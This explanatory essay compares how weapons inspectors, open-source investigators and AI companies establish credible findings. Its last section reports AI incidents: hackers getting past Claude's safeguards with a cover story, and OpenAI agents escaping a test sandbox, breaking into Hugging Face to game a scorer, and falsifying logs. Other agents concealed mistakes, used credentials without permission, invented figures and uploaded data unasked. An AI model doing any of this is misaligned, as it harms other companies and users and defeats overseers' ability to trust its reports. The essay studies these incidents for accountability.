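In Syria, open-source investigators also reached conclusions before official bodies did. In September 2018, five months after Bellingcat, a UN human rights commission said that a helicopter had apparently delivered the Douma cylinder, according to Al-Bab's *Syria conflict unanswered questions about Douma chemical attack* (2018). For its work on the 2017 sarin attack on Ltamenah, which the OPCW attributed to Syria in 2020, Forensic Architecture modelled the Syrian M4000 bomb. It used clues in material from a press conference that Russia's foreign ministry had held to defend Syria.

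Rapid open-source analysis did more harm than good after an explosion at Gaza's Al-Ahli hospital on 17 October 2023. The explosion reportedly killed hundreds of people, and Gaza's health ministry blamed an Israeli strike. Several newsrooms and independent groups analysed the footage, and some contradicted one another or had to correct errors they had published, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can’t Trust Our Eyes*. Malachy Browne of the New York Times explained that copies of a video can have a different frame rate from the original, so an analyst may miss a detonation. Weapon fragments, with a record of who found them and where, would probably have settled more than further analysis of the same clips.

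### The Berkeley Protocol

A video from a stranger's account has no chain of custody before someone downloads it, so an investigator can only document everything that happens afterwards. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), written by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) with the University of California, Berkeley, sets out how. It divides an investigation into six phases: searching, deciding what is worth collecting, collecting, preserving, verifying and analysing. Under the protocol, investigators should look for exonerating as well as incriminating material, and record which of their starting points are assumptions.

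Investigators who want to use a web page as evidence in court should save at least its address, its source code and a dated image of the whole page. They should also compute a hash of each file, which is a short string of characters derived from its contents. Even a slight change to the file produces a different hash, so a matching hash years later shows that nobody has altered the file since collection. They then store the original securely and work on copies.

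A hash cannot show that a video was genuine when someone uploaded it. An OPCW inspector who seals a soil sample in front of witnesses can vouch for where it came from, but an open-source investigator has to infer a video's origin from its content. The Protocol is also non-binding guidance.

Bellingcat and GLAN, a group of human rights lawyers, tried to make their evidence meet the standards of criminal courts. Their account, *The Justice & Accountability Unit*, describes a mock hearing in 2021 at which their evidence proved admissible under English law. The unit kept its work separate from Bellingcat's journalism, and it gave Ukrainian prosecutors information on more than 240 incidents linked to the destruction of the Kakhovka dam. It closed in July 2025.

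### Who films, who pays and who gets hurt

Open-source investigators depend on what people at the scene choose to film. The pictures of the Douma apartment building came mainly from Douma Revolution, a group of opposition activists, according to The Intercept (2019). Syria and Russia said rebels had staged the scene, so the source was a reasonable concern. Matching doorways proves where a camera was, but not what happened before filming began. Footage from the other side helps, as the Russian press conference on Ltamenah did, but investigators cannot count on getting it.

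Critics also object to Bellingcat's funding. It has taken grants from the National Endowment for Democracy, which the US Congress funds, and PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, supported its Douma survey. Bellingcat's best-known investigations accuse Russia and Syria. Defenders usually reply that its methods are public, so readers can check the results regardless of who paid for them. Such checks can expose fabrication, but they can't show whether funding influenced which cases Bellingcat chose to investigate.

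Findings against Western forces are a better answer to the charge of selection. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile killed about 175 people at a girls' school in Minab. In Reuters Institute's *New York Times’ Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations*, Browne describes how mapping videos of a recent strike in Iran showed that a school and a neighbouring military site were hit in the same wave. Satellite images then pointed to precision weapons. Several news organisations concluded that the United States was probably responsible. The Pentagon at first disputed this, but a US military investigation has since reached the same conclusion, according to press reports cited in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026).

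Bellingcat has also challenged the US government. After federal agents shot and killed Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, it published its findings as it made them. Higgins told Columbia Journalism Review that the group wanted to "preempt those lies" it expected from the government. This hardly suggests loyalty to a funder, but an inspector who announced beforehand that one side would lie would lose that side's cooperation.

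The risk to witnesses is harder to answer because it comes from the openness that makes the work credible. Aric Toler of Bellingcat told Big Think that if investigators show how they found something, an angry mob can find it too. In the MH17 case, the landscape that investigators used to locate the smoke trail also revealed the photographer's block of flats, in a town that separatists controlled. The court could hide its witness's identity and still let the defence question him for several days, whereas readers of a website that withholds a name have to take the witness on trust.

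### Fewer pictures, more fakes

This work became harder in 2026. Planet Labs, an American company whose satellites photograph most of the world's land every day, began delaying its images of the Gulf a week into the Iran war. In April, at the US government's request, it indefinitely stopped releasing images of the wider region, except case by case. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026), the company's stated reason was that an enemy could use the pictures to target allied personnel and civilians.

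The danger is real, but it does not explain an indefinite halt. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center, said that a two-week delay "solves the targeting problem", and suspected that the government wanted to avoid embarrassment. The Washington Post got around the restriction by using satellite images that Iran had published, which it checked against older Planet images and free European ones. It counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures at American military sites, far more than the public had been told about. But the count started from images that Iran, one of the warring governments, had selected.

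Williams (2026), in *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*, found that the free European images are now also delayed by 24 hours in four regions, one of which includes all of Gaza. The EU said the delay there was a response to threats from the wider war and had nothing to do with events in Gaza.

Material from the ground is scarcer too. Alison Killing of the Financial Times told Columbia Journalism Review that far less footage had come out of Iran and Gaza than out of Syria or Ukraine, partly because people who commit abuses have learned what investigators can do with it. Forensic Architecture gets most of its Gaza material through Telegram and similar channels, some of which admit its researchers only because members trust them. Outsiders may be unable to find the original posts, which makes the work harder for them to repeat.

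Convincing fakes have become easy to make. In January 2026 the White House posted a photograph of a protester's arrest that someone had digitally altered to add tears and darken her skin. Poynter (2026) reports that news outlets exposed the change, but only after millions of people had seen the image. The old methods still work, according to Fiorella in *Approaching Visual Investigations in the Age of AI Manipulation*, a summary of a talk by a Bellingcat researcher. But they take longer, because investigators waste time on images they can never verify and need more evidence before they can publish.

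Comparing independent sources is still one of the best defences against altered imagery. Strick (2026), in *OSINT Field Notes #13*, describes a Russian military site that was hidden on Yandex Maps under copied squares of forest, while other companies' images showed the buildings. Such comparisons require several suppliers willing to publish their images.

### Working from both ends

Inspectors and open-source investigators already use each other's material, as they did in Douma. Open-source investigators can record a scene before anyone cleans it up and tell inspectors which building to ask to see. They can also keep working when a government refuses entry or a veto ends an inquiry.

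Inspectors are slower than open-source investigators, but they can bring back samples of blood, soil and metal, and they can promise a witness some protection. There is no substitute for them in checking Iran's uranium. Anyone with a recent satellite image can see vehicles at the tunnel entrance in Isfahan, but someone has to go inside to weigh what is there.

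## Why some verifiers are believed and others are not

Few people who read an inspection report can test the samples or question the witnesses themselves, so they have to decide how far to trust the inspectors. A report should change a reader's mind only when the inspectors would probably have reported something else if the facts had been different.

### A model of credible reporting

Suppose a government claims that a rival has a secret weapon, and a reader thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false. A neutral body investigates and reports that the claim is false. This body correctly rejects 90% of false claims of this kind and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. Out of 100 false claims and 100 true ones, it would therefore reject 90 false claims and 10 true ones. Since 10 of those 100 rejections would be mistakes, the reader should now think the claim is 10% likely to be true.

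A body friendly to the accused might also reject 90 of the 100 false claims, but reject 70 of the true ones. Of its 160 rejections, 70 would be wrong, so a rejection should lower the reader's belief that a claim is true only from 50% to about 44%.

| | Neutral body | Partisan body |
|---|---|---|
| Reports "false" when the claim is false | 90% | 90% |
| Reports "false" when the claim is true | 10% | 70% |
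| Reader's belief in the claim after "false" | 10% | 44% |
| Reader's belief in the claim after "true" | 90% | 75% |

The last row shows why admissions are persuasive. Belief rises by 25 points when the partisan body finds against its friend, but falls by 6 points when it clears that friend.

Two audiences can disagree more after reading the same report. One reader might think a claim 30% likely and consider the inspection body neutral, while another thinks it 70% likely and considers the body partisan. If the body finds the claim false, the first reader's estimate falls to about 5% and the second's to about 64%. The gap between them grows from 40 points to about 60, even though both lowered their estimates and neither reasoned incorrectly.

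A report also changes what people think of the body that wrote it. Suppose a reader is 80% sure of the claim and thinks the body is equally likely to be neutral or partisan. A partisan body would usually deliver a "false" verdict, while a neutral one would be likely to do so only if the claim were false. After a "false" verdict, the reader's belief in the claim should fall to 64%, and their belief that the body is neutral should fall from 50% to 26%. A reader who was only 20% sure of the claim would lose hardly any trust in the body. Inspectors can therefore lose the confidence of one side just by reporting accurately.

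These rates are illustrative. Nobody can measure them for a real inspectorate, because the truth about a disputed claim rarely becomes as clear as it did in Iraq.

### What surveys have found

Most researchers in this area have studied whether approval from an international organisation makes people more willing to support a war. The political scientists Alexander Thompson and Terrence Chapman treat the Security Council as a source of information. Its members have conflicting interests, so their agreement suggests that a war serves interests beyond those of the government proposing it. Approval is most informative when it comes from a body that is hard to please, as with the partisan body's admission.

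Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues (2011), in *Let's Get a Second Opinion*, tested the idea with survey data and an experiment about a hypothetical American intervention in East Timor. An institution's endorsement raised support among Americans who valued that institution and among those who lacked confidence in the president. Both results fit the model, because people discount the opinion of an institution they think little of and have less need of a second opinion when they trust the president.

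Chu (2025), in *Social Cues*, argues that people follow institutions that represent a group they belong to, and that information is not the main reason endorsements work. His evidence includes nine surveys and survey experiments in the United States, Japan and Egypt. NATO's members are like-minded and have a reputation for siding with Washington, so its approval of an American intervention should reveal little. But its approval raised support among Americans, and once NATO had approved, the Security Council's approval added almost nothing. In Egypt, neither body's approval made much difference, but the Arab League's did.

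This is a problem for anyone who hopes neutrality alone will persuade the public. But group loyalty probably matters less when people judge a fact, such as whether a soil sample contained sarin, than when they decide whether to support a war.

In April 2014, the polling company YouGov ran an experiment that came closer to the inspectors' situation. It showed 2,000 Americans the summary of an invented investigation into US Marines who had killed four unarmed Afghans while chasing an attacker. Everyone read the same facts, but the verdict and the supposed author (the United Nations, an American military court or an American federal court) varied at random. Liberals rated the report fairer when it condemned the Marines, conservatives rated it fairer when it cleared them, and moderates showed no preference.

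The report's supposed author mattered less than the model predicts. Only 24% of conservatives had a favourable view of the UN, against 76% for military courts, so they should have found a guilty verdict from a military court much more convincing, but the difference was not statistically significant. Attributing the report to a military court instead of the UN did narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives over a guilty verdict, from 26 points to 18 on a 100-point fairness scale. Participants were probably harder to persuade than bystanders would be, because they were judging their own country's soldiers.

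There is less evidence about trust in the inspectorates themselves. *Busting Out* (Fair, Kaltenthaler and Miller, 2013) analysed a 2008 survey of 710 Iranians, 14% of whom wanted Iran to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. People who distrusted the IAEA were more likely to want this, as were those who feared an American attack on Iran's nuclear facilities. The survey cannot show whether distrust of the Agency turned people against the treaty or the reverse. It also predates the attacks of 2025 and 2026, which are unlikely to have improved the Agency's standing in Iran.

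### Methods and laboratories

A technical method is most persuasive when a hostile reader can repeat it. The IAEA showed that the Niger uranium papers were forgeries by pointing to errors that anyone with genuine documents could check, and the CIA did not dispute the result. After the Ghouta attack, the UN published its compass bearings, and outside engineers used the report to correct the American account of where the rockets came from. The OPCW has not published the engineering reports it commissioned on Douma, and a summary of them gives readers who already suspect it of bias no reason to be reassured.

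Independent laboratories have been quite successful at settling what a substance was. President Putin accepted that someone had used gas in Ghouta, both sides accepted that the Khan Shaykhun chemical was sarin or something very like it, and Russia did not contest that the Douma cylinders may have contained chlorine. In each case the remaining dispute was over who had released the chemical or how it had got there. But if someone tampers with a sample before it is tested, every laboratory will get the same wrong answer.

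### Who signs, and who may refuse

Having both Chinese and international members did little to make the joint study of COVID-19's origin more credible. The members had to agree on every rating, so readers could not tell who had been persuaded and who had given way. One member's conflict of interest further damaged the study's credibility. Mixed membership would be more useful if each member signed separately, because a Chinese scientist's signature under a finding unwelcome in Beijing would be the kind of admission that persuades people most.

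Inspectors also need to show whom they work for. Iraq accused UNSCOM of spying for the United States. In 2025 an Iranian lawmaker, Mahmoud Nabavian, alleged that security staff had found surveillance chips in IAEA inspectors' shoes. Accusations like these take little effort to make, and inspectors cannot easily disprove them.

When an inspection body publishes dissent, its opponents will immediately quote it. But if inspectors cannot disagree in public, their unanimity is very weak evidence. WHO accepted the risk of being quoted in 2025, when it disclosed that four members of its group on the virus's origin had asked not to be listed as authors. The OPCW was accused of suppressing dissent over Douma, and Russia still used the complaints against it for years.

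### Unwelcome findings and narrow mandates

Inspectors sometimes prove their independence by disappointing the governments that sent them, but it matters which governments they disappoint. The Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) risked little by blaming Islamic State for two attacks, because no government on the Security Council was going to defend Islamic State. The 2013 UN team took more of a risk by reporting signs of sarin in Syrian soldiers' blood, because this gave some support to the Syrian government while Western governments were accusing it of mass murder.

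An inspection body may not earn lasting trust even when it contradicts a powerful state. The IAEA contradicted the United States over Iraq in 2003, yet in 2025 Iran dismissed one of its reports as biased. Iranian officials might reasonably answer that the Agency's leaders have changed and that independence in one dispute does not prove independence in another. Inspectors who tried to win trust by ruling against each side in turn would also be less informative, because their findings would depend on which side they had ruled against last.

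A narrow mandate makes agreement easier by leaving out the most divisive question, who was responsible. The 2013 team could report sarin use without accusing anyone, which made its finding easier for Russia to accept. The YouGov experiment suggests that wording matters too. Calling the Marines' actions "war crimes" instead of violations of international law lowered the report's fairness rating by about 5%.

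But a narrow mandate protects inspectors only if the facts do not identify the culprit. At Douma the facts nearly did, because only a government could have dropped the gas cylinders from the air, so the Fact-Finding Mission's engineering analysis was as controversial as an accusation. If nobody has a mandate to name the attacker, governments that already have suspects will do so themselves.

### The OPCW runs short of money

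On 23 November 2026 the OPCW's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states that the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, attributes the gap largely to the United States. Dallafior had told staff by email that the "largest payer" had not made its full contribution for 2026. Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026) puts the missing sum at about €20 million. It quotes her as saying she had ordered every part of the secretariat to pause operations from 1 December to take stock and review plans for 2027.

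The OPCW has small financial reserves. In a cash-flow report, the OPCW (2023) put its reserve at €8.1 million, of which it had borrowed €5 million by the end of 2022. Even in full, the reserve would cover only about five weeks of the present budget. Raising more from members is difficult. The Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, on the 2021 budget, explains that budget decisions need a two-thirds majority and that the organisation aims for zero nominal growth in members' contributions, so inflation reduces their real value.

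No public evidence suggests that Washington withheld the money because it disliked a finding. The United States has long supported the OPCW's conclusions about Syria, and its cuts go far beyond weapons inspection. When the United States stopped paying the World Trade Organization in early 2025, US officials described a "general review" of funding for all international organisations, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-US pauses financial contributions to WTO, trade sources say*.

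The funding shortage is damaging work that the US government values. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, warns that the halt in American funding endangers efforts to find and destroy chemical weapons. According to Deutsch, the OPCW may have to pause destroying banned munitions in Syria. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, notes that two leading nonproliferation agencies face limits on their American funding even though the State Department had identified them as advancing "U.S. national security, economic interests, and global stability".

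Other bodies have similar problems. Experts told Defense One (2026) in June that the IAEA would have to fix its budget crisis before inspections under an American-Iranian peace plan could work. JURIST's *HRW report says UN funding crisis from unpaid dues puts human rights* (2026) cites Human Rights Watch's finding that the United States and China, which together supply nearly half of UN members' dues, have either not paid or consistently paid late.

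A funding shortfall can weaken a verifier's credibility as well as its work. If one government can halt operations by paying late, sceptics may suspect that inspectors avoid offending it, even if they never do. In the model, that suspicion alone raises a neutral body's 10% to something closer to a partisan's 70%. The suspicion would be hard to dispel if the money happened to arrive soon after a report that the US government liked.

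### Four forms of politicisation

Governments often accuse inspectors of being "politicised" without specifying how. A government can politicise an inspection by controlling its mandate, access or funding, or by misusing the report.

| What is controlled | Who can do it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The mandate | Members with a veto, or a voting majority | Russia vetoed the JIM's renewal; 82 states voted to let the OPCW assign blame |
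| Access | Whoever holds the site or the records | China withheld laboratory records; Iran closed its bombed sites |
| Money | Large contributors | American arrears at the OPCW |
| Use of the report | Anyone | Colin Powell quoted the IAEA on Iraq and left out the sentence that followed |

China's complaint is mainly about the mandate. China Daily (2025) quotes a Chinese diplomat, Wang Daxue, on "a growing tendency toward politicization and division" at the OPCW, where members increasingly vote instead of seeking consensus. The complaint deserves an answer, because a majority that can expand inspectors' powers at will can also use them against its opponents. But a strict consensus rule would have let Syria block any inquiry into its own attacks. China has also politicised access by refusing to release laboratory records.

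Misuse of a report differs from restrictions on mandate, access and money because it happens after the inspectors have finished. Israel's critics say it used the IAEA Board's June 2025 resolution to justify an attack. Even if they are right, that is no reason to doubt the Agency's measurements of Iran's uranium. The three restrictions can all change what inspectors find, but they do not always bias a report in one direction. An honest team without access will usually report that it cannot tell, which may suit a guilty government almost as well as being cleared.

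### Is neutrality possible?

Some critics would regard all these remedies as naive, because every inspector comes from some country, governments choose the directors and fund the inspection bodies, and even deciding which allegation to investigate is a political choice. On this view, the best available arrangement is to put partisans of both sides on the same panel and let them balance each other.

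The model gives this idea some support. Suppose the partisan above is joined by a second, biased just as strongly the other way, which reports "false" in 30% of cases when the claim is false and 10% when it is true. If the two reach their verdicts independently and both report "false", the reader's belief falls from 50% to about 21%. One partisan alone would lower it only to 44%, while a neutral body would lower it to 10%. But the two partisans would agree in only 34% of cases. In the rest, their verdicts would cancel out exactly and the reader's belief would stay at 50%.

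The members of the Biological Weapons Convention could not agree on Russia's allegations about Ukrainian laboratories, and the Security Council commission that Russia then proposed would probably have split too. Requiring such a panel to agree would not solve this, because its members may then bargain over the wording, as they did in Wuhan.

No inspectorate is perfectly neutral, as critics say, but the model does not require perfect neutrality. If a body wrongly rejected 20% of true claims, its rejection of a claim would still lower the reader's belief to 18%, and every verdict it delivered would be useful. Partisans are more useful watching the inspectors than voting on their report. In 2013 Syrian representatives watched the UN team hand over the Ghouta samples at Rotterdam airport, which made it harder for their government to allege later that someone had switched them.

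## Two AI incidents and who could check them

Governments created the inspectorates described so far and gave most of them some right to see evidence. AI companies answer to no equivalent body, so when one announces a dangerous incident, outsiders mostly see what it decides to show them. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, but it published little that outsiders could check. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) when the agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI let three outside researchers study the records, on terms it largely set.

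### Anthropic's espionage claim

In the 13-page report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic says that in mid-September 2025 it detected hackers using Claude Code, a version of its model that writes and runs software. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a handful of the break-ins succeeded. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as employees of cybersecurity firms who were testing defences. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation while banning accounts, notifying targets and coordinating with the authorities.

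The most striking claim was that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic's evidence was the pace of the requests, which numbered in the thousands at the peak and came several per second. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. This is good evidence that software was sending the requests, but the percentage is hard to interpret. The report applies it to "tactical operations", whereas Logan Graham of Anthropic told Congress that the hackers had automated 80 to 90% of work that previously required people. A program that sends several requests a second will account for nearly all the operations, even if people make every important decision.

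People also built the system that gave Claude its tasks. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called this the hardest part. He estimated that the whole operation would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

### What researchers could not test

After an attack, security companies usually publish "indicators of compromise", traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can look for in their own networks. Anthropic published none and did not name the victims or the hacking tools. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) noted that the company also did not disclose how it had identified the hackers.

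Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote, "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report." Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks, but pointed out that nobody outside the company could tell how often people had intervened or which tasks ordinary software could have done as well. The Stack contrasted the report with one published a month earlier by the security firm Volexity, which accused a different China-linked group of using language models and did include indicators.

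Klein replied that Anthropic was sharing indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. That may well have helped defenders, but it also meant Anthropic chose who could test its claim. The OPCW, by contrast, sent its full Salisbury report to all its members, including Russia.

The case against China was partly circumstantial. Klein told CyberScoop that the hackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with earlier Chinese operations, and that their targets would have interested China's Ministry of State Security. They mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. He said there was other evidence that he could not disclose. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Lin Jian, said he was not familiar with the report but objected to "accusations made without evidence".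 That phrase fairly describes what Anthropic had published about the hackers' identity, but the company may have had evidence it did not publish.

Some critics suspected a commercial or political motive. The security researcher Daniel Card called the report a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get freely available rival models regulated out of existence. Anthropic did have an interest in the story, and Graham used his testimony to argue for keeping advanced chips out of China. But Anthropic also admitted in the report that the hackers had tricked Claude with a cover story and that Claude had sometimes invented results, claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

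### Later support, and who could have checked

According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Graham repeated the account under oath on 17 December 2025 and added that Anthropic had shared technical indicators with partners. Sworn testimony makes a deliberate lie riskier, but this testimony came from the company that had made the claim. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, also has an entry on the campaign, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, which attributes it to a "likely China nexus" group. Nearly every technique in the entry cites the same source, and the details match Anthropic's report, so the entry seems to mostly repeat the company's claim rather than confirm it.

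The Hugging Face break-in eight months later gave the claim some indirect support by showing that AI agents could find and exploit weaknesses in a real company's systems with no person directing the attack. But those were newer models, and their abilities aren't evidence of who was using Claude in September 2025.

The attacked organisations could have checked much more. A breached company would have its own server logs, and an outsider with access to those and to Anthropic's records could have compared the times of the intrusion with the times of Claude's requests. A match would have confirmed the break-in and shown how much of it Claude carried out, and nobody would have needed to publish the victim's name. Identifying the hackers would have been harder, because that depended on comparisons with earlier operations and on evidence Anthropic was withholding. The authorities Anthropic notified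 were probably best placed to judge who the hackers were.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether its own data was affected, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

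The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in a supposedly sealed environment. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents meant to work alone found ways to communicate with one another and reach the internet, and hundreds of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face published its own 23-page account in late July. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to it. OpenAI also hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its findings. On 29 July it agreed to an investigation of the agents' behaviour by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

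### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They describe the terms of their access in unusual detail. OpenAI first invited the three for two days, then invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They spent a total of six days on its premises and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

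The agreement limited them to seven questions about the agents' conduct between 26 June and 13 July, and almost everything they studied dated from the last week of that period. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had gone, how well the company had responded, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

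OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. In return, the investigators could describe their terms and state whether OpenAI had cut anything important without acknowledgement. They said it had not. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records.

The investigators' main evidence was more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts recording each agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote out as it worked. OpenAI had picked about the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method likely to miss agents that had played other parts. It later added a broader set by running a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To test whether the collection was complete, the investigators took 100 random messages and looked for the transcript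 of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Few inspectors in earlier cases could measure how much evidence they were missing.

### What they established

About 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, then joined anyway.

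The investigation also corrected OpenAI's account of the motive. In July, OpenAI (2026) had said that "all evidence" pointed to agents hunting for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers within hours of first contacting one another. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's scorer did not actually run the check they were trying to defeat.

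OpenAI partly adopted this explanation in its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day. It acknowledged that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the answers. It also reported that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved, which supports the view that impossible tasks drove much of the cheating.

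### Why some records were unreliable

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. Those the investigators found were small, obvious tests. In these cases, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But the investigators could not rule out successful tampering, which would be the hardest kind to find.

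Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because of technical resets. Agents might have been able to delete or change some of the messages, because OpenAI copied them on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to one of its computing clusters. The investigators thought this unlikely because they had seen agents try to do so earlier and fail.

Many of the 1,300 transcripts were millions of words long or close to it, too much for anyone to read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model made mistakes, such as overlooking much of the data for an early chart, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the analysis did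 not make clear that this was deceptive. The same model had taken part in the break-in. The investigators did not catch it lying but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. Repeating part of the work with another company's model would have made the results easier to trust.

They could not run experiments on the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. That was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant nobody outside OpenAI could test explanations of the agents' behavior.

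### Was it independent?

Critics argued that the terms ruled out a truly independent inquiry. OpenAI had chosen the period and agreed to only seven questions, so the investigators could not look into the warning signs in May or the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also cut parts of the report, and it controlled the data and the computing. Because the investigation depended on its invitation, it could invite no one next time if it disliked the result. In the critics' view, OpenAI got credit for an outside investigation without the scrutiny that an air crash investigator would bring.

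The investigators acknowledged part of this. They wrote in a footnote that they "might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after serious incidents, and that this concern had affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They still stood by their substantive conclusions. They thanked OpenAI for answering questions openly and sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and called the exercise an excellent precedent. They also said they needed AI to do such an investigation in the time they had.

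OpenAI called the investigation independent and described the incident as a "warning shot" for itself and the world. The best evidence of its good faith is what it disclosed about subjects the investigators could not examine. OpenAI admitted in its technical report that an internal team had noticed in late May that agents were using a message board and reaching the internet. After another alert on 27 June, on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI conceded that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

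The investigators' conclusions look independent, since they contradicted OpenAI's first account of the motive and drew attention to falsified records, but the terms of the investigation were not independent. The joint study of COVID-19 in Wuhan is a close parallel, because there too the host negotiated the questions and the visitors had only days to work. OpenAI shared raw data more freely than China did, but readers still have only the company's word on how it handled the warnings.

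### OpenAI's disclosure rules

In early September, outside researchers revealed an incident that OpenAI had not disclosed. They found about 17,000 posts by its agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers, and rebuilt deleted pages from the site's public edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI said it had treated the wiki posts as a research finding, whereas the break-in had security consequences for another company.

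On 16 September OpenAI published rules for disclosing such cases, along with six more incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026) write in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* that the company will report simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Any employee can flag a case and can appeal to senior leaders if overruled. Complex cases, generally those involving other organisations, will take longer, so another incident like the Hugging Face one would probably have no fixed deadline.

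Forlini (2026) points out in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that the rules are voluntary. OpenAI says the industry has no explicit standard for disclosure. The Next Web objects that OpenAI has signed the European Union's code of practice for AI, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. But reports under that code go to regulators, so OpenAI is right that the code does not settle what companies should tell the public.

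None of the six incidents seemed as serious to Forlini as the Hugging Face break-in. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model left notes telling its later self to conceal mistakes. Another model used exposed credentials, without permission, to look for earnings figures in a California county. When it couldn't find them, it made some up. Models also uploaded data to public file-hosting services without asking the user. The earliest case dated from October 2025, about eleven months before OpenAI disclosed it.

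### Accuser, witness, host and custodian

In an international inspection, different parties usually make the accusation, control the site and analyse the samples, whereas an AI company can fill nearly all of these roles itself.

| | Ghouta, 2013 | Espionage claim, 2025 | Hugging Face, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reported it | Many governments | Anthropic | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Who held the evidence | Survivors, both sides in the war, foreign intelligence agencies | Anthropic and the targets | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
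| Who set the questions | The UN, on terms agreed with Syria | Anthropic | OpenAI, by agreement with the investigators |
| Who analysed the evidence | UN inspectors and two designated laboratories | Anthropic | Both companies; METR and Redwood, mostly using OpenAI's model |
| Who decided what to publish | The UN | Anthropic | Each company for its own account; the investigators, subject to OpenAI's cuts |

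Anthropic accused China, was the main public witness and kept the logs. OpenAI's own agents were to blame, so it was more like a state under inspection than an accuser. Its consent mattered as much as Iran's does to the IAEA, but unlike Iran, OpenAI had no treaty obligation to consent.

Investigators of an AI incident have the advantage of speed over weapons inspectors. METR and Redwood began work eight days after OpenAI's announcement and published after 36, about as fast as the OPCW in Salisbury. They could copy records and search them by computer. But a log is easier to alter than the proteins in a survivor's blood, so investigators need to check it against records that someone else holds.

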